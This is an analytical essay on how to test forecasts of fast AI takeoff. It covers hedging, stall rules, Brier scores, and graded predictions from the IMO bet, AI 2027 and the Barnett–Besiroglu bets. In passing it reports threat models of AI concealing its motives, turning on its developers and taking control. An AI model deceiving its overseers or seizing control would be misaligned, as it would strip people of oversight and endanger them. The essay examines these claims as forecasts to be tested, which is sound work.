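A hedge is a qualification that reduces what a forecast rules out. Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, described how admirers of a failed theory rescue it by adding an assumption or reinterpreting the theory after the event. He wrote that this is always possible, but that it destroys or at least lowers the theory's scientific status. He also thought astrologers protected themselves beforehand by making predictions so vague that they could hardly fail.

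Some added assumptions are acceptable. The blog post *Howson and Urbach vs Popper* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2018) quotes Popper's rule that a new assumption must not make the theory less testable. The assumption of an unseen planet, which saved Newton's laws, easily meets this rule because, as the philosopher Worrall explains, it gave the theory extra content that astronomers could test independently.

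But scientists who applied Popper's standard strictly would have rejected some very good theories. If the Earth moves around the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift against distant ones. Astronomers couldn't detect this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists were right to persist in such cases, because every theory faces "an ocean of counterexamples" (quoted in LSE's *Science and Pseudoscience*).

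Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that neither its rivals nor common sense would lead us to expect, and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if it predicts nothing new or its new predictions keep failing. For example, Newton's programme predicted the return of Halley's comet, while Lakatos complained that Marxists explained why the first socialist revolution happened in backward Russia only after it had happened.

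The hard core of the fast-takeoff view is that AI will improve AI faster and faster once it is good enough at research. The protective belt contains assumptions about when this will happen, which kind of AI will do it, and what might delay it. Supporters may change these assumptions after a stall, but a change is fair only if it leads to a new prediction that can fail. Predicting that next year's models will be somewhat better isn't enough, because almost everyone expects that.

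Lakatos's criterion has one serious gap for our purposes. He allowed that a degenerating programme could recover but set no time limit, so its supporters can always wait longer.

### Five ways to protect a forecast

The simplest way to protect a forecast from being refuted by a plateau is to leave out the date. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, quote Sam Altman's 2021 claim that "technological progress follows an exponential curve". That would be true whether progress doubled every year or every century. Doubling every century means growing by only 7% in ten years, which few measures could distinguish from a complete stall. Adding a doubling time would make the claim testable. The historian Henry Adams took more of a risk in 1909, when he predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. We can say he was wrong only because he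 gave a year.

An escape clause, such as Chalmers's "absent defeaters", can also protect a forecast from refutation. After he presented the argument, the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) took the phrase to mean "absent anything that may get in the way", which would make his argument impossible to refute. His published definition is much narrower and doesn't cover diminishing returns, but it is unclear about resource shortages, a likely cause of a plateau. Chalmers says that a shortage might count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity to build better AI was never there. If AI progress stopped for lack of electricity, his supporters could therefore call the shortage a defeater, while his critics could say that the capacity never existed.

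The philosopher Prinz (2013) points out that the likelihood of superintelligence depends on the likelihood of defeaters. A forecaster can therefore make the clause fair by giving one probability for a defeater and another for superintelligence without one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a listed defeater will prevent superintelligence this century, and a 90% chance of superintelligence if no such defeater occurs. The overall chance of superintelligence is then 54% (0.6 × 0.9). The chance of a century with neither a defeater nor superintelligence is only 6% (0.6 × 0.1), so that outcome would count heavily against the forecast.

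Ray Kurzweil protects his forecast against a plateau by predicting that a new method will replace the one that has stalled. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he calls each method a paradigm. He argues that progress within a paradigm follows an S-curve, growing exponentially and then leveling off, but that progress as a whole stays exponential because "each time one paradigm runs out of steam, another picks up the pace". A speaker at the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) similarly said that at least twenty paradigms were waiting to take over from Moore's law, though nobody could be sure which would win.

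If forecasters treat a stall as merely the end of one paradigm, they can count both growth and a stall as confirming their theory. Popper met this problem in Vienna in 1919, when he described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler. Adler immediately explained it with his theory of inferiority feelings, though he hadn't seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

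Kurzweil did more than this to make his theory testable. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and named a measure that covers every paradigm, the computing speed that $1,000 buys. By his count, it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. If it had kept doubling every year, $1,000 would have bought about 260,000 times as much speed in 2019 as in 2001. A long gap between paradigms would leave the actual speed short of that figure, even if people said many replacements were waiting.

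A fourth way to protect a forecast from a plateau is to say that AI hasn't yet reached the critical threshold. In 2017, the AI researcher François Chollet described the theory of an intelligence explosion as beginning with a "seed AI" that has "general problem-solving abilities slightly surpassing that of humans". In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky agreed that this was roughly what he had meant by the term. If the explosion is supposed to start only after AI crosses this threshold, no plateau below it can count against the theory.

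But Yudkowsky added that recursive self-improvement was only one part of the larger question of how quickly AI gains ability. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any human, without anything he would call a seed AI. If fast progress below the threshold supports his view, slow progress there should count against it. A forecaster can make the threshold testable by naming something that should rise as AI approaches it. For example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would have to raise research productivity by about 15% to reach the threshold. Researchers can measure how far below 15% a laboratory is and whether the gap is closing.

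The last way to protect a forecast is to say that today's systems are the wrong kind of AI, as Byrnes does when he denies that language models are early versions of AGI. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares say something similar about whether AI will be friendly. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes them calling language models "noisy sources of evidence" about the models' own motives, because developers train them to seem friendly. Such a claim may well be true, and it becomes testable if its author says what the wrong kind of AI will never be able to do. Byrnes partly does this by expecting language models to level off at about the economic impact of the internet or the car.

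### The Mechanize essay

Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's whole theory is untestable in this way. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues accept that nobody can produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but they argue that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing about earlier systems. They also complain that its supporters have explained each new generation of language models only after seeing it.

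The three run Mechanize, a company that builds environments for training AI to do people's jobs, and its business would suffer if governments followed the book's advice to stop developing superintelligence. This is a good reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Most of the essay is about AI's motives, but the part about takeoff concerns what Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between before and after. They argue that safety methods have to work on the first try once AI goes from being too weak to kill everyone to being strong enough. Barnett and colleagues ask why the line should be so sharp. They expect AI to spend some time in between, much like Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. During that time, people could notice problems and fix them, as OpenAI did in making its models more controllable from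 GPT-1 to GPT-5.

Whether people can fix problems during the middle period depends on how long it lasts compared with the time needed to find and fix each one. Barnett and colleagues write as if only an instantaneous change could prevent these repairs. But if each round of repairs takes six months, a middle period of five years leaves time for ten rounds, while one of three months leaves time for none. Their argument therefore needs a fairly slow takeoff, and their main reason to expect one is that most technologies develop incrementally. They give no minimum length for the middle period, so their forecast is hard to refute as well. They could fix this by naming two levels of ability and the shortest time they expect AI to take to get from one to the other.

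Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a slow takeoff would save us. They compare AI to captive dragons, which would turn on their owners once fully grown, however fast they grew. If they are right, a long plateau would delay the disaster but wouldn't be evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows whether slow-growing dragons would be easier to tame, because dragons don't exist, whereas AI developers have made their systems safer by trial and error.

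When the essay by Barnett and colleagues appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected to the insistence that only empirical evidence could support an argument. This is a fair point about why someone might believe in a fast takeoff, since a good theoretical argument can justify a fairly high prior probability. But the argument's supporters still have to say which observations would lower that probability.

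Barnett had made a similar complaint before, and one reply was that falsifiability is symmetrical. If two theories predict the same things until takeoff, no earlier evidence can favor either one, so it is unfair to call only one of them unfalsifiable. This is correct for that pair of theories, because the likelihood ratio between them is 1. But some theories are vaguer than others. Suppose one theory says that the sky will be green, another says that it won't, and a third says that it could be either. Neither outcome can refute the third theory, but if it gives each a 50% chance, the evidence will favor whichever of the other two is right by a factor of two.

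### How long a temporary stall can last

The same reasoning gives us a way to count a plateau against a forecast. Suppose a forecaster says that temporary stalls last 1.5 years on average and are equally likely to end in any month, however long they have already lasted. Their lengths then follow an exponential distribution, and the probability that a temporary stall lasts more than *t* years is:

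> e^(−*t*/1.5)

For three years, this probability is e^(−2), or 0.135. If the stall is permanent, the probability that it lasts three years is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.135, or about 7 to 1 against the stall being temporary. Someone who was 90% sure at the start that it was temporary would fall to 55%, and someone who began at 50% would fall to 12%.

The table shows how this ratio depends on the average length that the forecaster gives.

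| Length of the stall so far | Average of 6 months | Average of 1.5 years | Average of 5 years | No average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 7.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 3 years | 403 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 6 years | About 160,000 | 55 | 3.3 | 1 |

If a forecaster gives no average stall length, nobody can calculate a ratio above 1, so no stall ever counts against the forecast. A forecaster who says 1.5 years and changes it to five after three flat years reduces the ratio from 7.4 to 1.8. If they had said five years at the start, a short stall would have counted against them, because a five-year average gives only a 10% chance that a stall will end within six months, compared with 28% for a 1.5-year average.

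A forecast can still include the average when its value is uncertain. A forecaster who thinks six months, 1.5 years and five years are equally likely averages gives a three-year stall a probability of 0.23, which makes the ratio 4.4.

If the lengths of temporary stalls follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1.5 years, a temporary stall will last another 1.5 years on average, however long it has already lasted. A forecaster can therefore truthfully say every year that progress should resume in about eighteen months if the stall is temporary, even as the stall becomes less and less likely to be temporary. If stalls were instead equally likely to have any length up to three years, the average would still be 1.5 years, but a stall of more than three years would refute the forecast. Forecasters should therefore state the distribution as well as the average.

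The ratio of 7 applies to the odds people held when the stall began. Someone who first considers the question after a flat year has probably already taken that year into account, so they should count only the next two. A temporary stall has a 26% chance of lasting another two years, which gives a ratio of just under 4.

How much a plateau counts against a forecast also depends on who chose the measure and when. If ten independent measures each go through one temporary stall, there is a 77% chance that at least one stall will last more than three years. A sceptic who looks through all ten afterwards and picks the flattest will usually find what looks like good evidence of a permanent limit. A believer in takeoff can make the opposite mistake by switching to whichever measure is still rising.

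### A stall rule to fix in advance

A good rule uses a measure that still has room to rise, such as the ECI, and a noise band, so that a trivial gain doesn't end a stall. The models that set ECI records typically lie about 1.2 points from the trend, so a band of 3 points would exclude most random variation. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the record should rise by more than 3 points in about eleven weeks. Even at the pace of 6 points a year among models that don't reason at length, this would take only six months. A full year without a gain of more than 3 points would therefore be a stall rather than a slowdown.

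The most difficult part is deciding how to treat a stall caused by money or regulation. A stall caused by a ban on training large models would not be evidence about whether AI can improve itself. A fall in investment is harder to interpret, because investors may leave after seeing that progress has stopped. The forecast can also affect funding. Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts, and Kurzweil quotes an IBM research director's suggestion that Moore's law was just a set of industry expectations and goals. Confident forecasts of takeoff may attract the money that keeps AI improving, and a widespread belief that AI has stalled may drive it away. The rule should therefore accept a funding cut as an excuse only if the cut comes before the stall or soon after it starts.

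With these parts filled in, the rule might read:

> The measure is the best published score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, calculated by today's method. A stall occurs if twelve months pass without a score more than 3 points above the record. Its length is counted from the date of the record, and it ends when such a score is published. Temporary stalls last 1.5 years on average, with exponentially distributed lengths. The count pauses while the US government bans the training of the most advanced models, or while the five largest investors in AI data centres together spend at least 25% less than in the year before the record. A spending cut that begins more than six months after the record does not pause the count.

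An excused period doesn't count toward the length of a stall, but it doesn't reset the count to zero either. After two flat years, a one-year ban and another flat year, the stall has lasted three years, and the ratio is 7.4.

Forecasters who predict self-sustaining acceleration should accept a stricter test. They claim that AI progress will keep speeding up even if outside inputs stop growing. Once they say this acceleration has begun, they can blame a stall on funding only if funding has fallen, not if it has merely stopped growing.

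### The walls of 2024 and 2025

Two waves of plateau claims show what such a rule would have done. In November 2024, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Other news reports described new models that had improved less than their developers hoped, and many people concluded that AI progress had stalled. People made similar claims in August 2025, when many users found GPT-5 a smaller improvement than they had expected from its name.

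Nobody set a rule like this beforehand, so we can only apply it in hindsight. On the ECI, neither wall appeared. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, more than twice as fast as before. GPT-5 scored 150, so a stall starting with that model would have required that no other model score above 153 by August 2026. By June, the trend had reached about 162, and the record-setting models had stayed close to it. The record then rose to 174 in November, 24 points above GPT-5.

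Sutskever's narrower claim concerned only pretraining. The index doesn't refute it, because much of the later progress came from reasoning models. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical essay from 2025, also describes traditional pretraining as saturating while reasoning models improve. So one method may well have levelled off just as another took over, as we would expect from Kurzweil's theory.

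How much credit his supporters deserve depends on what they said at the time. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models two months before the reports of a wall. Anyone who said in November 2024 that these models would restore or increase the pace of progress within a year made a new prediction that could easily have failed but came true, which is progressive by Lakatos's standard. Someone who said only that a new method would turn up eventually was also right, but could have said the same thing after five years without progress.

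These walls did not appear, which counts modestly against the people who predicted them. Suppose that in August 2025 a sceptic had given a 50% chance of a twelve-month stall, and a gradualist had given 5%. The absence of a stall would then favour the gradualist by a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. A believer in fast takeoff could also have said 5%, so the result doesn't help us choose between fast and slow takeoff.

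### What the ARC-AGI scores add

Chollet, who argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion was impossible, also created ARC-AGI, a series of tests meant to measure how well an AI handles problems unlike those it has seen. In ARC-AGI-2, an AI has to work out the rule behind a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on this test in May 2025, according to Chollet and his colleagues. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

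Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games, rose even faster. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and the leading models scored below 1%. On the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79%.

The low early scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 were never good evidence of a plateau. When every model scores between 0% and 3%, a test can't show whether models are improving, just as it can't when every model scores near the maximum. Anyone who took the low scores as a sign of a lasting limit was proved wrong within eighteen months on ARC-AGI-2 and within eight on ARC-AGI-3.

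The steep rise that follows is also easy to misread. Interconnects argues that AI companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals. They spend up to millions of dollars on data that looks almost identical to the test questions, though they don't train on the questions themselves. Models at first scored 0–5% on new tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, and soon afterwards models that could have trained on similar material scored above 20%. If the ARC-AGI scores rose for this reason, they show that AI companies can quickly master a type of problem once they concentrate on it, but they show much less about how AI handles problems that nobody has prepared it for.

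Sceptics can't repeat this explanation after every test that AI passes, because then no score could count against their view. The explanation is fair if they use it to make a prediction. For example, a sceptic could ask an independent group to write a new type of test, keep it secret from AI companies, and give it to each new generation of models. If training on similar material explains most of the progress, scores on the secret test should rise much more slowly than scores on public tests of similar difficulty, and the explanation fails if both rise equally fast.

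### Sceptics' own undated walls

Interconnects also predicts that "eventually, saturation will come", because current progress depends heavily on computing power, which is getting more expensive. This prediction gives no date, which is as much a fault here as it is in a takeoff forecast.

We can apply the same arithmetic to a forecast that progress will hit a wall. Suppose a sceptic expects the wall in three years on average, with the same chance each month. The probability of six years without one is e^(−2), or 0.135, so six years of steady progress would favour someone who expects no wall over the sceptic by about 7 to 1. About a year and a half has passed since the essay appeared. If it had given a three-year average, the ratio would now be only about 1.6, but it gave no average, so the ratio stays at 1.

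Other parts of the essay are easier to test. It predicts that AI will make a great deal of progress without "an obvious acceleration", and suggests that research may even be slowing down, though "it will take years to know for sure". METR's uncertain estimate that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before counts against this. The essay also predicts that, if it is right, AI companies will use a falling share of their computing power for research and a rising share to serve customers. If small additions to research brought extremely rapid progress, companies would have good reason to do the opposite. This is a fair prediction, and companies could settle it by publishing both shares.

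Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, has long argued that Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for endless exponential growth. In 2005, he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and predicted that use would level off at around 72%. According to Fisher and Severini, use is now about 92% in the United States and still rising. Modis had called the prediction notional rather than scientific, but because he gave a number, we know how far off it was.

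The larger dispute between Modis and Kurzweil is harder to settle, since Kurzweil replied that they disagreed only about how long the curves would take to level off. But neither side has to wait for the plateau to test its view. On a standard S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached. A quantity at 10% of its ceiling grows at 90% of its original rate, and one at half its ceiling grows at half its original rate. Someone who thinks AI is well into an S-curve should therefore expect percentage growth on their chosen measure to be slowing already.

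METR's time horizons have instead grown faster, with the doubling time falling from seven months to about four. A sceptic can reply that a new S-curve began with reasoning models, or that time horizons are the wrong measure. The first reply turns Kurzweil's defence against forecasts of rapid growth. Like Kurzweil, the sceptic needs to say how high the new curve will go and when it will start to flatten.

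## How forecasts that have come due should be scored

A probability forecast is seldom simply right or wrong, so we need a rule for scoring it. The most common is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to say what they believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who thinks an event has a 16% chance can expect a score of 0.134 by saying 16%, 0.16 by saying 0% and 0.25 by saying 50%. But some questions are harder than others, so a Brier score means little without a rival's score on the same question. The likelihood ratio directly compares two forecasts.

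### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that events would settle before any takeoff, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) says that an AI built before the contest had to reach a gold-medal score, within the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. They staked their reputations rather than money.

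In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score of 35 points out of 42. A prediction market on the question resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of gold | 8% | 16% |
| Brier score after the gold medal | 0.846 | 0.706 |
| Brier score if no AI had won gold | 0.006 | 0.026 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.08, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, it would have been 0.92/0.84, or only 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour. Both forecasts did badly, however. Early traders on the prediction market put the chance between 40% and 58%, and even a 40% forecast would have scored 0.36, with a likelihood ratio of 2.5 to 1 over Yudkowsky's.

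Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem in one of those years. By his rule, the hardest problem would be problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, in which case it would be problem 3. The rule mattered in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed. Problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule selected problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve. In 2025 the rule selected problem 6, the only problem that both gold-winning systems missed.

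The 4% event therefore didn't happen, and Christiano's Brier score for it is 0.0016. His two scores average 0.42, but comparing that with Yudkowsky's worse score of 0.71 would be unfair because Yudkowsky gave no probability for the hardest problem.

### What a surprise in mathematics says about takeoff

Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3. He reasoned that a win would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort than on the smooth improvement of ever larger models.

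The same post contains good reasons for a smaller update. Few people had invested in theorem proving, and it had no trend to extrapolate, so a surprise there is weak evidence about fields in which companies compete hard. Christiano called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems. The gold medal wasn't a jump, because a slightly worse system existed a year earlier. AI got better at mathematics sooner than either man expected, which is better evidence about when capabilities arrive than about how fast takeoff will be.

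One commenter on the post thought onlookers should multiply Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's by about 1.05 instead of 2, since neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed that doubling it would be unreasonable. At 1.05 per win, Yudkowsky would need about 14 independent wins to double his relative weight.

### AI 2027's dated predictions

The scenario *AI 2027* contains far more predictions to grade. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published it in April 2025. In it, AI comes close to automating all coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent about a year later.

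It is fairer to score a detailed scenario on its main trends than on its plot, because every added detail makes the whole story less likely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the particular goals the scenario gives its AI were perhaps 10% or 20% likely. Leaving out unlikely events doesn't solve the problem, because if some extraordinary event has a 3% chance each month, the chance of at least one in two years is 52%.

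*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with the events of 2025. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, lists the main figures to watch in 2026. The table combines these figures with the outcomes so far.

| Due | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | 74.5% |
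| June 2025 | Leading company worth $500 billion | Reached by October 2025 |
| Late 2025 | Leading company earning $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| End of 2026 | Leading company earning $55 billion a year | Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion in October |
| End of 2026 | AI completes coding tasks of about three working weeks 80% of the time | No reliable measurement |
| End of 2026 | AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast | Probably reached at Anthropic |

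The scenario also put the leading company's value at $2.5 trillion in 2026. In a reply to the AI newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors noted that revenue had moved further ahead of the predictions since the grading.

Lifland and Kokotajlo turn each result into a pace, where 100% means that AI is keeping up with the scenario. Their overall figure was about 65%, which they raised to about 75% in July 2026. The method of averaging makes a big difference. They averaged by category, which gave 58–66%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and they didn't want these to dominate. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Since they were grading their own work, it is somewhat reassuring that they chose a method that gave a lower figure.

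At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. These dates assume that AI follows the scenario's path at a constant fraction of its speed, which nobody has tested.

Several grades depend on exactly what one scores. Coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. Graders should score the published curve, because otherwise forecasters could choose the better version afterwards. Some successful predictions deserve little credit. For example, Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that their description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

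In a survey of predictions for 2025, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Like these respondents, the scenario was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, but its revenue forecast was more accurate.

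### The grade that changed most

The scenario's predictions about AI speeding up AI research looked poor in February 2026. The AI Futures Project explains that it overestimated the speedup for early 2025 because METR had not yet published the trial in which AI slowed developers down. By late 2025, AI was helping about as much as the scenario had assumed for early 2025.

Nine months later, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled changed the assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI's contribution makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which they say is five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's figure of 1.9 for the end of 2026 is not directly comparable because it covers only software research, while overall progress also depends on growth in computing power. If software normally supplies half of the progress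 and AI speeds up only that half, software research has to go 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast.

The result counts in favor of the 2025 scenario but against the authors' newer model. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo's version of that model, which was the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. If the estimate of 1.7 is right, the Brier score for that forecast is at least 0.92. People who give the authors credit for the scenario should count this miss too.

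However, METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3, in which case AI's contribution can't have reached 1.7. We can allow for this by weighting the two possible scores by their probabilities. With a 60% chance that the contribution did reach 1.7, a forecast of 4% has an expected Brier score of about 0.55 (0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.0016).

### Criticism of the model

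Interconnects objected to the scenario's research multipliers, which rise from 2 to 4, then 100, and eventually 1,000. The essay argues that AI could reach such speeds only if research were limited by how quickly people can write code and use computing power efficiently. Researchers also spend much of their time examining data, developing intuitions and taking risks on large training runs. METR's estimate shows that a multiplier near 2 is plausible despite this, but it is not evidence that a multiplier of 100 is.

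The blogger Titotal published a detailed critique of how the AI 2027 forecasters had calculated their dates. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, says everyone agreed the critique was of high quality. The forecasters have since described serious weaknesses themselves. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what time horizon, if any, would show that AI can automate coding, and that people disagree strongly about how much the growth of time horizons should accelerate.

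That second assumption can easily determine the date. Suppose the horizon is two hours today and doubles every four months. It will take 40 months to grow about a thousandfold, to roughly a year of full-time work. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the same growth takes 26 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40. That 40-month date is the same whether the horizon starts at two hours or two seconds, so today's measurements hardly affect the answer.

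FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timelines forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario, thought AI would take about three times as long to become a superhuman coder as the other authors expected. Anyone scoring *AI 2027* should therefore score FutureSearch's forecast separately.

### How the authors changed their dates

The forecast dates have changed several times, and the milestones have changed too. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same test for a company's whole research staff.

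| Date of forecast | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| 2024, when they began writing | Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 |
| December 2025 | A new model gave May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo moved that median to mid-2028 |
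| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors thought a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

The change to 2028 came before publication, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported this at the time. The essay compared the scenario to a fast case, at about the 80th percentile, rather than a central estimate. Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese press report, described the December dates as a delay of about four years. But the model's default settings at the time were Lifland's, and he had always expected a later date than Kokotajlo, so the delay partly reflects a change of forecaster. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to correct such misunderstandings in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and made Kokotajlo's settings the default. The AI Futures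 Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported the move to mid-2028.

These revisions look like honest updating because the forecasters announced them before the original dates had passed, gave reasons, and moved dates both earlier and later. Someone trying to avoid a miss usually waits until the forecast is almost due, then moves the date later and stops mentioning the old one.

Earlier forecasts should still count after a forecaster updates them. One way to do this is to score the probability the forecaster held on each day and average the results. Suppose someone gives an event a 50% chance for a year, lowers this to 20% for the next year, and the event doesn't happen. Their average Brier score is 0.145 (lower is better), compared with 0.04 for someone who said 20% throughout and 0.25 for someone who stayed at 50%.

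We should also score probabilities for fixed dates instead of tracking changes in the median. If an event has the same chance of happening each month until it occurs, and its median date is three years away, the median will still be three years away after a year without it. A forecaster who moves the median back by a year has therefore made no mistake, as long as the probability of the event happening by the original median date falls from 50% to 37%.

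Mowshowitz warns in *AI #194* that if 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, some people will call the forecasters discredited. He argues that they should lose some credibility but not all of it. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion in 2027 and a sceptic gives 5%, a year without one favours the sceptic by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9 to 1. If both repeat those forecasts for 2028 and 2029 and no explosion occurs, the ratio grows to almost 7 to 1.

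### What AI 2027 has not yet risked

The scenario's most important claim about takeoff is that AI will go from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year, and that year hasn't started. According to The Indian Express, METR found that people at Anthropic still control the research and mostly use AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that AI will soon do more on its own. The predictions for 2025 and 2026 therefore test the scenario's account of the lead-up to takeoff, but provide little evidence about the takeoff itself.

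A reader who defended the scenario in a comment at Interconnects argued that once AI can do all research engineering, people working without AI would need perhaps five more years to build an AI that could automate the rest of AI research. To fit those five years into one, research would have to go five times as fast on average, and the scenario needs a still higher average because it also reaches superintelligence within that year. If a company automated its coding and then failed to reach a fivefold speed-up, that would be strong evidence against the claim, but a company that still needs its engineers can't provide this evidence.

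The scenario's later events, including an explosion of robot manufacturing in 2028 and the AI taking control by 2030, are even further from being tested. They also depend on superintelligence arriving first.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's bet

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who later wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* with Ege Erdil, responded to an online post that gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet at even odds that AI would reach no more than one of them by the start of 2026. They also offered a version lasting until 2030, at 3 to 1 in their favour. One person took each bet.

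| Milestone | Result by the start of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU | Unclear, though average scores had passed 90% |
| A training run using 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of computing | None at 10³⁰, and no clear case at $1 billion |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Yes, in 2024 |
| Over 80% on the hardest APPS programming problems | Unclear |
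| Gold at the IMO | Yes, in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably washes and stacks dishes at human speed | No demonstration that met the conditions |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving system | No published figures that met the conditions |

A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised for mathematics met the MATH condition in May 2024 with a score of 91.1%. The Olympiad gold was therefore at least the second milestone to be met, and Barnett and Besiroglu lost both bets. They had already conceded, Barnett in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023.

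Barnett's explanation of what went wrong is more useful than the result. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult. When he downloaded it, he found that about 80% of the problems needed only routine calculation. The best earlier score, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, a small model even then. He also noticed that faulty programs could pass the APPS tests, and that reaching the computing milestone only required an existing trend to continue for three and a half years. The dishwashing robot was the only milestone he still considered a good choice.

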